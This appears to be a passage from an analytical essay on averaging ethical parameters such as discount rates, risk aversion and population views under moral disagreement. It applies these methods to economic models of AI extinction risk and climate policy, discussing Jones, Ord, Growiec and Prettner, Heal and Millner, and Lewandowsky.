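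Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a guide to the tool, distinguishes democratic rules, which use voting or bargaining, from others such as following the favourite theory. The organisation built the tool partly to show how much results differ between rules, and acknowledges that it can be hard to say which rule is right for a particular problem.

For an application to public health, Rethink Priorities invented projects with effects of roughly equal magnitude, so that differences in the results would reflect differences in values. This is sensible for that purpose, but it leaves out most of what makes the rules give different results in Dana's case, where the full policy's net value is about 5,000 times as large on one view as on the other. Someone modelling extinction would have to restore that difference in scale before comparing the rules.

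## What would averaging change in models of AI catastrophe?

Economists who model AI catastrophe either give δ and η a single value each or try several values and report each result separately. None of the models described here averages over ethical views, but their equations are simple enough to show how averaging would change the results.

### The values in current models

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for much faster growth. He adds up the discounted utility of everyone alive at each date, so later people count. In the fuller of his two models, δ is one percentage point above the birth rate, or 2% if the birth and death rates are both 1%. He tries η at 1.01, 2 and 3.

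Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and estimates the best level of spending on safety. He sets δ at about 1% and η at 2, and gives later generations no weight. At his central values, the best level is still 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. It rises to 29.5% if he also values one future population as large as today's.

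Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the size of the risk, how much of it spending can remove, how effective the spending is, the value of a life and the time until the danger arrives. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%, although it was zero in a third of the runs. He kept δ and η fixed, so the simulations cover uncertainty about the facts but hardly any disagreement about ethics.

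P(doom) is the probability that AI ends in human extinction or something comparable. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) use a grid of values from 0.2% to 5% for δ and from 0.7 to 2 for η. They list uncertainty about the discount rate as a limitation, and call the question of how different people's attitudes to risk would combine "uncharted territory".

They also account for population through the discount rate, starting from average utility in each year. If the population grows at a rate n whatever happens with AI, replacing δ with δ − νn gives average utility at ν = 0, total utility at ν = 1, and views in between for intermediate values of ν. Even at ν = 0, extinction still means losing the whole future, because average utility counts in every year that anyone is alive. No value of ν gives a person-affecting view, though Jones's zero weight on later generations comes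 closer.

A newer model, in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), needs no price for human survival because Gan reports the risk of catastrophe and the loss to customers separately, without converting one into the other. The model describes a laboratory that divides its computing power between serving customers, research on stronger AI models and research on safety. In one plan, the laboratory works only on safety at first and then develops its models along the usual path. If safety research is just productive enough for the laboratory to keep the plan's promises, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services.

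### What survival is worth

Any model that does set such a price needs a value for the future that extinction would destroy. In the simplest case, humanity enjoys one unit of welfare a year for as long as it survives. With a constant δ, that future is worth

∫ exp(−δt) dt = 1/δ

years of present welfare. It is worth 1,000 years at δ = 0.1% and 33 years at δ = 3%. If half of a group holds each view, averaging their discount factors gives the average of 1/δ, which is about 517 years. At the average δ, 1.55%, the future is worth only 65 years.

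Suppose a policy gives up one year of present welfare to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The patient half of the group values the cut at ten years of welfare, and the impatient half at a third of a year. The cut is worth 5.2 years if we average their discount factors, so the policy passes easily, but only 0.65 years if we average δ, so it fails.

The result is more extreme if the views about δ follow a gamma distribution. Integrating Weitzman's average discount factor over all future years gives

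∫ [β/(β+t)]^α dt = β/(α − 1)

if α is above 1. If α is 1 or less, the integral is infinite, although every individual view with a positive δ puts a finite value on the future. The distribution then has so much of its weight near zero that the huge values of 1/δ there have no finite average.

Since α is the square of the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation, the average becomes infinite once the standard deviation reaches the mean. With a mean δ of 1.1%, a standard deviation of 0.78% makes the future worth about 180 years of present welfare. A standard deviation of 1.05% gives about 1,000 years, 1.09% gives about 5,000, and 1.10% gives infinity. No survey can measure the spread of ethical opinion that precisely. The expert answers collected by Drupp and colleagues were well past the threshold, with a mean of 1.1% and a standard deviation of 1.47%.

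For a gamma curve with that mean and standard deviation, the infinity comes entirely from the very distant future. The next thousand years are worth about 320 years of present welfare, and the next million are worth about 8,800. An analyst could get a finite answer by stopping the calculation at some date, but the chosen date would then determine the answer.

Any weight on δ = 0 also makes the average infinite. A planner would then pay any finite price for even the smallest reduction in the risk of extinction. One remedy is to allow for extinction from other causes. Growiec and Prettner show that a constant background risk of h a year adds h to the discount rate, so survival is worth the average of 1/(δ + h). With the same gamma curve, that average is about 280 years if h is 0.1% and about 940 years if h is 0.01%.

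Forecasts of the background risk h are very uncertain. Growiec and Prettner think that natural hazards alone would leave humanity at least a few hundred thousand years, and that nuclear and biological weapons might shorten this by a factor of ten or a hundred. If a planner gives δ = 0 a weight of 10%, that view alone contributes 300 years to the average when humanity can expect to last 3,000 years, and 30,000 when it can expect 300,000. Averaging therefore replaces a hard question about ethics with a hard question about asteroids and wars. Uncertainty about h also causes the same problem as uncertainty about δ, because the lowest values again dominate the average.

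Weitzman's own survey can't be used in a model that needs δ, because his economists gave discount rates for consumption. The survey's mean and standard deviation give an α of 1.81, and the formula then gives a finite value of survival, 56 years. But that is the value of £1 a year for ever, not of a constant stream of welfare.

### When the discount rate cancels

In some decisions about extinction, δ makes no difference. In Jones's simpler model, a society runs a powerful AI for some number of years, which raises consumption but might kill everyone. He assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that survivors enjoy the higher consumption for ever. A constant population of N people with utility u(c) then has total welfare of Nu(c)/δ. The factor N/δ multiplies both the potential gain and the potential loss, so it drops out of the decision.

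Toby Ord, a philosopher, noticed that this holds much more widely. Ord, in *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, takes a future worth V and a technology that would multiply welfare by k in every later year. If humanity survives its development with probability s, developing it is worth skV. This exceeds V if

s > 1/k

so people should accept a 50% risk of extinction to double welfare permanently, whatever their δ. The discount factors can follow any pattern over time as long as V is finite. They can even be Weitzman's average factors, so a group that disagrees only about δ gets the same answer from averaging as each member gets alone. With some background risk, V is finite at δ = 0 too, and the rule still holds.

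The rule also works whether the analyst adds up everyone's utility or each year's average utility. But it works only if the technology doesn't change the number of people or the later risk of extinction, and if its benefits are proportional in every year.

Ord is disconcerted by the implication that a technology that made life ten times better would be worth a 90% risk of extinction. He answers that there may be a less risky way to get the same benefits. Someone dying of thirst might reasonably pay a million dollars for a bottle of water, but not if a nearby shop sells one for a dollar. People who worry about AI mostly want to develop it more slowly and carefully, not to give it up, and Ord acknowledges that the value of a delay does depend on δ.

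Suppose a technology would permanently double welfare. Developing it now carries a 10% risk of extinction, and waiting would reduce that to 5%. If the status quo continuing forever is worth 1, developing the technology now is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. With a discount rate of δ, waiting τ years is worth 1 − exp(−δτ) for the years before development plus 1.9 × exp(−δτ) for the years after. The longest delay worth accepting is the τ at which the two options are equal.

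| How δ enters the calculation | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| δ = 0.1% | 118 years |
| δ = 3% | 3.9 years |
| Average of the two rates, 1.55% | 7.6 years |
| Average of the two discount factors | 88 years |

The two camps agree exactly about whether to take the gamble if waiting is impossible, but they differ by more than a century about how long to wait. Most current disputes about AI policy concern the pace of development, so policymakers seldom face the purely now-or-never choice that Ord's result covers.

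### Faster growth and longer lives

δ also matters when AI speeds up growth instead of raising welfare by the same proportion in every year. In his fuller model, Jones considers a "singularity" that makes consumption infinite at once. With η = 2, utility has an upper limit, so even infinite consumption is only somewhat better than being rich. At his usual discount rate, the singularity is worth a risk of extinction of up to 7.1%. When he lowers that rate by 1.45 percentage points, the figure falls to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as the effective discount rate does. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring people close to the upper limit eventually, so the singularity only brings the gain forward, while extinction destroys everything that comes after it.

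With logarithmic utility there is no upper limit, and patience can have the opposite effect. In Growiec and Prettner's figures for AI that raises growth to 30% a year, lowering δ from 3% to 0.2% raises the acceptable risk from 45% to 88% if η = 1. A patient planner gives more weight to later years, when the gap between fast and slow growth is widest. If η = 1.5, the same change in δ lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk, but their table supports this only for the lower values of η.

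Jones's most surprising result is that medical advances could justify much larger risks. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk for a singularity at η = 2 rises from 7.1% to 30%, or to 91% with the lower discount rate. Extra years of life don't run into diminishing returns as extra consumption does, so Jones describes them as being "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. In slides for a July 2025 talk, Jones adds that even with η = 3, people should accept a risk of about 25% to halve the death rate, and that large risks remain acceptable if the social discount rate falls to zero.

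The 91% depends partly on assuming that the birth rate stays constant, so that lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. Jones therefore gives a second example in which a fixed number of people are born each year. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the population, and a utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would accept a 50% risk of extinction to achieve it.

This is Ord's rule with k = 2, except that the number of people doubles instead of the welfare of each. The result depends on population axiology. On the total view, the larger population is worth the gamble. If an analyst uses average utility in each year, doubling the population at the same standard of living adds nothing. On a person-affecting view, the gain is the extra years people alive now would get. Changing the axiology might undermine Jones's result, though setting δ to zero doesn't.

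### Averaging over η

The acceptable risk depends far more on η than on δ in Jones's models. In the simpler one, a society should keep running the AI until

annual risk × value of a year of life = growth rate

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. Jones puts that value at 6 for an average American today. If the AI adds 10% a year to consumption and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, people should stop when it reaches 10. With logarithmic utility, that takes 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk is about one in three. With η = 2, a year of life becomes more valuable much faster as people grow richer, so they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%.

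In the fuller model, introducing the AI carries a one-time risk, and the planner goes ahead if that risk is below a cutoff. For AI that raises growth from 2% to 10%, the cutoff is 35% at η = 1.01 (Jones's stand-in for logarithmic utility), 4.9% at η = 2 and 1.9% at η = 3. Jones's 2025 slides give 33% for logarithmic utility and "2% or less" for η = 2 and η = 3.

Now imagine a planner who gives each value of η a credence of one-third. She can average the three cutoffs. She can average η, which gives almost exactly 2, and calculate one cutoff from that. Or she can follow the expected-choiceworthiness rule and average the welfare that each view assigns to the two options. Jones's equations give these results:

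| Basis for the cutoff | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite |
|---|---|---|
| η = 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% |
| η = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| η = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| Average of the three cutoffs | 13.9% | 34.4% |
| Average η | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| Average welfare | 17.6% | 83.4% |

If the AI raises growth to 10% and carries a 10% risk of extinction, the planner rejects it when she averages η and accepts it under the other two methods. If the risk is 15%, she accepts it only when she averages welfare.

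The last row of the table averages the value of each future across the three views. Measured in years of today's consumption, the future without AI is worth 350, 325 and 317 on the three views, and a future in which AI brings 10% growth and nobody dies is worth 538, 342 and 323. The averages are 330 and 401, so the planner can accept a risk of up to 1 − 330/401, or 17.6%.

This cutoff is a weighted average of the three separate ones, each weighted by the value of the successful future under that view. This value is highest under the near-logarithmic view, which therefore gets 45% of the weight instead of a third, and 89% in the singularity column. With exactly logarithmic utility, the singularity has infinite value, and even a tiny credence in that view would lead the planner to accept any risk short of certain extinction.

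Averaging over δ made the planner more protective of the future, but averaging over η makes her more willing to gamble with it. Both results arise because the view on which the most is at stake has the most influence, not because the planner has a general preference for caution. That view is the most patient one when averaging over δ, and the one on which extreme wealth is most valuable when averaging over η. The total view had the most influence in Greaves and Ord's cases for much the same reason.

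Averaging the cutoffs is no more neutral than averaging welfare, because it is equivalent to averaging welfare on a different scale. If the planner first rescales the three views so that the successful future is worth the same on each, averaging welfare also gives 13.9%. In the singularity column, the cutoff is 34% on one scale and 83% on the other.

Averaging η does not avoid the problem either, because it discards the disagreement. It produces the same answer as if all three views agreed that η is 2.

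Even people with the same η can disagree about AI. Jones points out that life is worth less, in years of consumption, to people who consume less. With η = 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years' consumption to someone who consumes half as much as the average American. An AI that adds 10% to consumption for a 2% risk of extinction is worth running if a year of life is worth less than 5 years' consumption. So the poorer person would want to run it, but the average American would not. A survey that asked people how much risk from AI they would accept would mix differences in income with differences in values.

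In practice, perhaps nobody will take an average. Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will decide whether to deploy such systems. They suspect that these people have an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk, in which case humanity would act as if it were much less risk-averse than its typical member.

### The hidden zero point

Growiec and Prettner find far lower acceptable risks than Jones does. With η = 1.5, δ = 3% and AI that raises growth to 30%, their acceptable risk is 0.28%, even though a lower η and faster growth should both make the gamble more attractive. Most of the gap comes from a difference in the level of consumption at which life has no value.

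Jones adjusts this level for each η so that a year of life is always worth six years of today's consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead fix it at a minimum consumption of 1, without matching it to any estimate of the value of life, and express actual consumption as a multiple of that minimum. Their tables imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the minimum. A year of life is then worth about 11 years' consumption if η = 1, about 430 if η = 1.5 and about 47,000 if η = 2. The last two figures are far above any estimate based on what people pay for safety.

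If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, as in Jones's work, Growiec and Prettner's equations give an acceptable risk of about 16% instead of 0.28%. So their conclusion that a planner with η above 1 should reject AI unless it is almost perfectly safe depends heavily on the zero point. Varying δ and η over a wide grid didn't reveal this, because the zero point stayed the same throughout.

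The zero point also affects the result of averaging. Suppose a planner gives equal credence to η = 1, 1.5 and 2 in their model, with the same δ and growth. The acceptable risk is about 40% if she averages the utility numbers as they stand, but about 0.02% if she first rescales them so that an extra pound today adds the same welfare on every view. In Jones's model, with 10% growth, comparable changes of scale only move the result between 14% and 18%, because his three views already agree about the value of a year of life at today's consumption. Information about the value of life stabilises the average there more than any choice of aggregation rule does.

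### How much later people should affect spending

The value of future people enters most openly in Jones's work on safety spending. At his central values, the best share of GDP to spend, x, solves

exp(6.93x) = 4.23 × M × (1 − x)²

where M is the value of survival as a multiple of its value to people alive today. The left side rises with x because each extra pound removes less risk than the last. The right side falls because people give up more valuable consumption as they have less of it left. If later people don't count, M is 1 and the best share is 15.8%. Each future population as large as today's adds about 2.7 to M.

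A planner might be evenly split between placing no value on a future population, which makes it best to spend 15.8% of GDP, and valuing that population, which makes it best to spend 29.5%. If she averaged the two shares, she would spend 23%. If she averaged welfare instead, she would spend 25%. The choice of method makes little difference when the two recommended shares are this close.

Views about the far future are usually further apart. Suppose the planner has 95% credence that later people don't count and 5% credence in a view that values a thousand future populations. The best share on the second view alone would be 83%. The credence-weighted average of the two views' best shares is 19%, but the share that maximises average welfare is 63%, for ten years.

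Jones's 8.1% is an average of the first kind, the mean of the best shares across his simulations, each calculated as if the planner knew that simulation to be correct. A planner who doesn't know which simulation is correct would have to choose the single share that does best on average across all of them, which may not be 8.1%. The published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), concludes more modestly that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios even if later generations count for nothing. That conclusion doesn't depend on an average over ethical views, because giving later generations a positive value can only raise the best share.

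## Does an averaged parameter settle a disagreement about values or hide it?

Jones's case for spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI safety holds up across different ethical views better than most conclusions about extinction. When ethical views recommend different policies, somebody has to choose between them, and some economists defend averaging as the fairest way to choose.

### The case for averaging

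In *Agreeing to disagree on climate policy*, Heal and Millner (2014) regard δ as a basic ethical judgement on which reasonable people can disagree, like a view about abortion or the death penalty. Stern and Nordhaus both acknowledged in print that other ethical positions were possible, yet each ran his analysis with only the value he preferred. Heal and Millner think that an economist who does this imposes his own ethics on everyone else, and that he should instead represent the spread of views in society and give each of them some weight.

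An analyst who refuses to average still gives weights to the competing views. Using only Nordhaus's δ gives his view a weight of one and Stern's a weight of zero. Taking the rate from financial markets also weights people's views, because those with more money to save or borrow have more influence on market rates. In *Discounting the Distant Future*, Heal, Kaufman and Millner (2023) criticise the US Environmental Protection Agency for using market rates without grappling with the ethical debate. An average at least has weights that other people can see and challenge.

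Averaging also counts views that a single choice would ignore. Heal and Millner recalculated the social cost of carbon, giving equal weight to Stern's δ of 0.1% and Nordhaus's of 1.5%. For every η from 1 to 3, the result lay between the costs calculated from each δ alone. Under this method, they write, "Everyone's opinion counts", and they add that nobody can complain that the policy came from an economist's morally high-handed assumptions.

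This is a strong argument against treating any one value of δ as neutral, but it gives less support to a particular average, since a vote would also count everyone's opinion.

### Equal weights on which scale?

Heal and Millner start from an efficient division of consumption among people with different values of δ, as Gollier and Zeckhauser did. For two equally large groups with the same η, their discount factor for welfare at time t works out as

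[½ exp(−δ₁t/η) + ½ exp(−δ₂t/η)]^η

With η = 1, the compromise is the plain average of the two discount factors. As η rises, it moves towards the factor given by the average of the two rates. For Stern's and Nordhaus's values of δ, the compromise gives welfare in 200 years 43% of the weight of welfare today if η = 1, 32% if η = 2 and 28% if η = 3. A lower η therefore puts the compromise closer to Stern's position. Heal and Millner suggest that economists can estimate η from taxes, asset markets and surveys, but η is also one of the ethical parameters in dispute.

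Their claim that the compromise is equitable depends on how they scale each person's utility. They give everyone's utility the same weight at the start, so both groups begin with half of all consumption. The less patient group's share then falls, reaching 6% after 200 years if η = 1. Because that group never gets more than half, it would be better off if the planner split consumption equally at every date. The division is efficient, but it's hard to see why the less patient group should consider it fair.

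The planner could instead scale the utilities so that each person's whole discounted future counts equally. With η = 1, the less patient group would then start with 94% of consumption, and welfare in 200 years would have 10% of the weight of welfare today instead of 43%. Both versions give the two groups equal weight, but they scale utility differently.

A defender can rightly reply that stating the scale lets others challenge it, but people then still have an ethical question to argue about. Heal and Millner hope that averaging will free researchers to concentrate on empirical questions, such as how much damage warming does. In *Values in Time Discounting*, the philosopher Heilmann (2017) gives reasons to doubt that ethical and empirical questions can be separated so easily. He distinguishes scientific judgements, which aim to establish what is or will be the case, from ethical judgements,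 which aim to say what is right or good. The usual method of discounting mixes them, because δ may include a forecast of extinction and η has to represent attitudes to both risk and inequality.

Heilmann asks economists to spell out which of their judgements are ethical, which are scientific and how each depends on the other. He doesn't ask them to remove values from their work, which he thinks may be impossible. To meet his request, an analyst who takes η from tax records and puts it into the formula above should explain that she is also using it to decide how much each ethical view counts.

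### One person's doubts and many people's convictions

When Dana averages over the total view and a person-affecting view, she allows for the possibility that she is wrong. Greaves and Ord suggested that a group could use the same rule, but its members may have no such doubt. If five of 100 advisers are certain of the total view and the other 95 are certain of the person-affecting view, the group would still adopt Dana's policy under this rule, even though each of the 95 thinks it would do harm equivalent to a net loss of 20 million lives.

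Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, discuss a body of theory for each of these situations. Theories of moral uncertainty are about what an individual ought to do when she is unsure about morality. Public reason liberalism is about how a society should deal with reasonable disagreement. Its central principle is that a state may act only in ways that it can justify to all reasonable people. Five advisers expect an enormous gain, but their expectation does not give the other 95 a reason they can accept.

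The two kinds of weight also have different justifications. Citizens have equal votes because a society owes them equal respect, however well or badly they reason. Nobody owes respect to a theory, so its weight should depend only on how plausible it is. MacAskill and colleagues borrow voting rules to handle credences, and the mathematics works well there, but the justification for equal votes doesn't apply. The fact that 5% of people hold a view doesn't mean it has a 5% chance of being true.

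The best reply is that disagreement should make people less certain. If an adviser thinks her colleagues are about as likely to be right as she is, she should give their view some credence. Based on her own beliefs, the policy would then pass under the expected-choiceworthiness rule as long as her credence in the total view exceeded one in 5,000.

This reply might well succeed, but somebody has to persuade the advisers of it. An analyst who turns the proportions into credences assumes the advisers already accept it. Surveys could test this assumption by asking people how sure they are. Drupp and colleagues asked experts for the lowest and highest r they would accept, but asked for only one value of δ. Their results therefore show how much δ varies between experts, but very little about how much any expert doubts her own answer.

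A government can sometimes avoid settling a disagreement about values. List and Valentini, in *Philosophy of science meets political liberalism*, argue that competing moral views can support the same political conclusion, so some questions that moral theories answer have no determinate answer in politics. Both philosophers and economists support a 2% discount rate, for example, so a government can use it without deciding why it is right. But this works only where the views support the same conclusion. They disagree on how long to delay a dangerous technology, where a δ of 0.1% justified a delay of 118 years and a δ of 3% justified a delay of less than four.

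### A policy that nobody would choose

A planner who averages parameters can adopt a plan that everyone opposes. If every gain and loss in the mixed plan that Ann and Ben both wanted were reversed, both would reject it, but a planner who discounts at their mean rate of 4% would adopt it. Averaging their discount factors avoids this, because the plan's value is then the average of Ann's and Ben's valuations, which is negative when both are negative.

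Averaging can still produce a spending level that neither side thinks is right. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky gives an example in *Harnessing uncertainty*, a post on the blog Shaping Tomorrow's World. If climate change causes $5 trillion of damage at the end of the century, preventing that damage is worth $2.2 trillion today at a discount rate of 1% and $18 billion at 7%. Giving the two rates equal weight, he concludes that it would be worth spending more than $1 trillion. That is about half what people who favour 1% would be willing to spend, and more than 50 times what people who favour 7% think the benefit is worth.

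That alone doesn't make the result illegitimate. Most compromises are outcomes no side would have chosen alone. But people usually accept a compromise because they took part in the bargaining, got something in return or agreed beforehand to be bound by a vote. None of this applies to the people who favour 7%. An analyst chose the weights for them, and they receive nothing in exchange for the trillion dollars.

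The impatient side also gives way every time the benefit is distant enough, because the most patient views then dominate the average. Dong and colleagues defend this by arguing that impatient people have little interest in the far future, but those people do have an interest in today's cost.

### Whose values should count?

Weitzman surveyed economists with doctorates, and Drupp and colleagues surveyed people who had published on discounting. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but disagree on why*, surveyed philosophers. Nesje and colleagues point out that economists have had almost exclusive influence on official discount rates, although it isn't clear that economists have any special expertise in what we owe to later generations. Dong and colleagues used a survey of the general public.

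If δ were a fact, the right people to ask would be those who are best at estimating it. Expertise is a weaker qualification for choosing a value. Philosophers have probably heard more of the arguments about δ than most people, which is a good reason to listen to them, but it doesn't give them the authority to decide for everyone else. Answering a questionnaire doesn't give anyone that authority either. The 2,160 economists Weitzman surveyed were unelected, and he asked them for a gut feeling, which is an odd basis for a decision that binds other people.

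Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, raise the problem of representation in the study of existential risk, which covers human extinction and other permanent losses of humanity's potential. They argue that the field's most influential approach rests on a combination of views that few people share: total utilitarianism, which tells us to maximise the sum of welfare; transhumanism, which sees value in moving beyond present human biology; and strong longtermism, on which effects on the distant future can matter most. In one survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the wider family of views that includes total utilitarianism.

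They also warn that expected-value calculations can make unrepresentative moral preferences look objective. In their view, a deliberately neutral definition of existential risk can be worse than an openly partisan one, because readers find it harder to reject values they can't see. They doubt that averaging over moral theories solves this. It tends to favour total utilitarianism once an analyst assumes large future populations, and they think it is unclear how a method designed for individuals should apply to groups.

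A view's unpopularity matters to whether a government may act on it, even though, as Cremer and Kemp acknowledge, it doesn't count against the view's truth. Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to discuss policies on catastrophic risk and a wider public to approve them. They think it extremely unlikely that such a group would sacrifice a billion living people for a minute improvement in the chance of a distant utopia. With Dana's credences, the expected-choiceworthiness rule would justify losing up to 5.1 billion present lives to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. That cut is much larger than a minute improvement, but many assemblies would surely still refuse. An analyst therefore can't present the rule's answer as a stand-in for what a democratic process would choose.

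Assemblies need an aggregation rule too. Cremer and Kemp's definition of democracy includes a vote or something similar after deliberation, so someone must still choose how much weight each view gets. The advantage of an assembly is that its members can question the experts, hear the other side and change their minds before they vote. Cremer and Kemp also argue that diverse groups reach better answers, but the evidence they cite comes largely from models of problem-solving, in which some answers are better than others. This evidence more clearly supports asking a diverse group how likely a catastrophe is than asking it for the correct δ.

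They also argue that voters are unlikely to tolerate risks that could kill them. This protects people who are alive but does little for people not yet born, who can't vote. In *Harnessing the uncertainty monster*, Lewandowsky, Freeman and Mann (2017) criticise market rates because the unborn poor, who will suffer most from climate change, have no influence on bond prices. The same criticism applies to every survey of δ, since the unborn can't answer surveys either.

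For discounting, a trustee could speak for future people. People who live in 200 years will presumably want their welfare to count in full, so the trustee would argue for a δ of zero. Extinction is harder, because the decision determines whether there will be any later people to represent. Giving votes to people who may never exist assumes they have a stake in coming to exist, which person-affecting views deny. Leaving them out gives the decision to people whose own survival and comfort are at stake, which favours those views. Any choice of electorate therefore favours one side of the dispute the vote is meant to resolve.

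### When uncertainty "disappears"

Lewandowsky and colleagues used gamma discounting to merge 192 candidate discount rates into one schedule. They combined six levels of uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, four emissions pathways and two paths of economic development into 48 growth forecasts. They applied four ethical views to each forecast, pairing a δ of 0% or 3.15% with an η of 0.5 or 2.2. They gave the lower δ a weight of 65% and the higher 35%, and weighted the two values of η equally. The resulting certainty-equivalent rate falls below 2% by 2100.

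In an earlier post on Shaping Tomorrow's World, *We must discount, but how much?*, Lewandowsky wrote that analysts must "integrate out" ethical ambiguities they can't resolve. In the later post, he writes that the uncertainty about δ has "disappeared" after gamma discounting, then immediately corrects himself and says that the final rate merely takes it into account. But he adds that, for practical purposes, decision-makers now have a single number. The study itself concludes that the discount rate falls steeply "irrespective of one's ethical stance".

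The next table isolates the ethical disagreement by holding growth at 1.6% a year, the study's average for the century. It shows how much someone holding each view would pay today to prevent $1,000 of damage in 83 years.

| Ethical view | Weight | Discount rate | Value today | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0%, η = 0.5 | 32.5% | 0.8% | $515 | 87% |
| δ = 0%, η = 2.2 | 32.5% | 3.5% | $54 | 9% |
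| δ = 3.15%, η = 0.5 | 17.5% | 4.0% | $38 | 3% |
| δ = 3.15%, η = 2.2 | 17.5% | 6.7% | $4 | less than 1% |
| Average of the discount factors | | 2.0% | $192 | |

The ethical disagreement alone brings the rate down to 2%. Nearly all of the average comes from the first view, which has a third of the weight. The other three imply rates well above 2%, even after a rough allowance for the study's spread of growth forecasts, so the study's conclusion holds for the average but not for most of the views in it. Someone who holds one of those three views has no reason to accept a rate below 2% except that other people disagree with her.

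The view that dominates may also have few supporters. Lewandowsky and colleagues chose the values and weights to match the survey by Drupp and colleagues, then paired each δ with each η as if people chose the two independently. But some economists who set δ at zero choose a high η to avoid demanding enormous sacrifices from people alive now. Lewandowsky and colleagues mention Partha Dasgupta's calculation that δ = 0.1% and η = 1 would require people to save 97% of their income. The first view in the table is even more demanding. In a simple growth model of that kind, it implies that saving more is always better, so there is no best savings rate.

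Putting 65% of the weight on δ = 0 and the rest on 3.15% closely reproduces the mean and spread of the survey's answers, but the 65% isn't a count of opinions. Only 38% of the experts chose a δ between zero and 0.1%. The resulting difference in the weight given to future welfare grows with time. At 400 years, the two-value version gives future welfare 65% of the weight of present welfare, while the figures that Drupp and colleagues report imply between 25% and 53%.

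The study also treats its growth scenarios as the opinions of imaginary experts who will never agree. Freeman, who co-wrote it, had recommended with Groom that analysts pool growth forecasts and keep only the values separate. The emissions pathways it averages range from aggressive cuts to business as usual, so the discount rate depends partly on whether governments will cut emissions, even though the rate is meant to help them decide whether they should. This is reasonable for evaluating one small project but circular for evaluating global climate policy.

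A careful reader can still undo much of the averaging, since Lewandowsky and colleagues state their weights and plot the rate for each ethical view beside the combined one. They also warn that a single global rate carries "considerable hidden ethical baggage", because the people who enjoy future wealth may not be those who suffer the damage. Most of this information is lost when someone uses the combined schedule outside the study.

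### Tests for an averaged parameter

A reader can first check whether the analyst has stated the weights and explained what they mean ethically, since the numbers alone may not be enough. Dutch guidelines for evaluating medical treatments discount costs at 4% a year and health at 1.5%. These rates are public, but few readers will realise that, over 30 years, they roughly double the value of health relative to money. *Contributions of decision science to ethical priority-setting in climate and health research* recommends that analysts state the ethical positions behind their discount rates.

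The analyst also needs to defend the weights. Citing a survey explains where a number came from, but not why those respondents should decide, why each should count equally or why the analyst measured everyone's welfare on that particular scale. If the weights are one person's credences, she needs to say why she holds them, and if they are shares of a population, the analyst needs to explain why the people who disagree should accept the result.

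The analyst should also vary the weights, including any that she set without noticing. In the example above, if everyone who favours a δ of 3.15% also favours an η of 0.5, while overall support for each value of δ and η stays the same, the rate rises from 2.0% to 2.6%. If they all favour an η of 2.2 instead, the rate falls to 1.6%, and preventing the same damage is worth more than twice as much. Varying only the credences can make a result look more robust than it is. Dana's policy passes whether her credence in the total view is 1% or 10%, but changing the scale reversed the result.

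Finally, a reader should be able to recover the result that each view gives by itself, which isn't possible from the averaged rate. The four camps in the table produce the same rate over 83 years as a group that unanimously favours 2%. Everyone in the unanimous group would pay about $190 to prevent $1,000 of damage, while the four camps would pay between $4 and $515.

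## What can an analyst report instead of one number?

An analyst can leave the ethical parameters open and show how the recommendation depends on them. She can give the result for each ethical view, list only what every view accepts, or report the point at which the recommendation changes.

Take again the AI technology that would permanently double welfare but carries a 10% risk of extinction if developers launch it now. This time, a government can make them wait either two years, which cuts the risk to 7%, or ten years, which cuts it to 5%. With the future without the technology again worth 1, waiting τ years and then surviving the launch with probability s is worth

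1 + (2s − 1) exp(−δτ)

The same formula works for a person-affecting view with no pure time preference. If people alive today die at a rate of 2% a year, that 2% takes the place of δ.

| Option | Total view, δ = 0.1% | Total view, δ = 3% | Person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Wait two years | 1.86 | 1.81 | 1.83 |
| Wait ten years | 1.89 | 1.67 | 1.74 |

The analyst could report this decision in several ways.

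| Form of report | Result |
|---|---|
| One averaged parameter (total view only) | ten years if she averages the discount factors, two years if she averages δ |
| Each view side by side | ten years on the patient total view, two years on the other two views |
| What every view accepts | two years is better than launching now; ten years is unranked against both |
| Switching points in δ (total view only) | ten years below 0.57%, two years from there to 3.6%, launch now above 3.6% |
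| Switching point in credence (patient total view against person-affecting view) | ten years if credence in the total view is above 12%, otherwise two years |

### Each view by itself

Side-by-side results let readers find their own view and see what it implies, but they give the decision-maker no recommendation. Four values of δ, four of η and three population axiologies already make 48 combinations, so the analyst has to choose which ones to print. Readers may then take the middle column for a fair compromise, when it is in the middle only because of that choice. All the columns can also share an assumption that nobody varied, as Growiec and Prettner's did with the zero point of utility.

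### Where the recommendation switches

On the total view, waiting ten years is as good as waiting two when 0.90 exp(−10δ) = 0.86 exp(−2δ), which gives a switching point of δ = 0.57%. A decision-maker only needs to judge whether δ is above or below that figure. The choice of average can change the decision, since in the survey by Drupp and colleagues the median δ of 0.5% favours waiting ten years and the mean of 1.1% favours waiting two.

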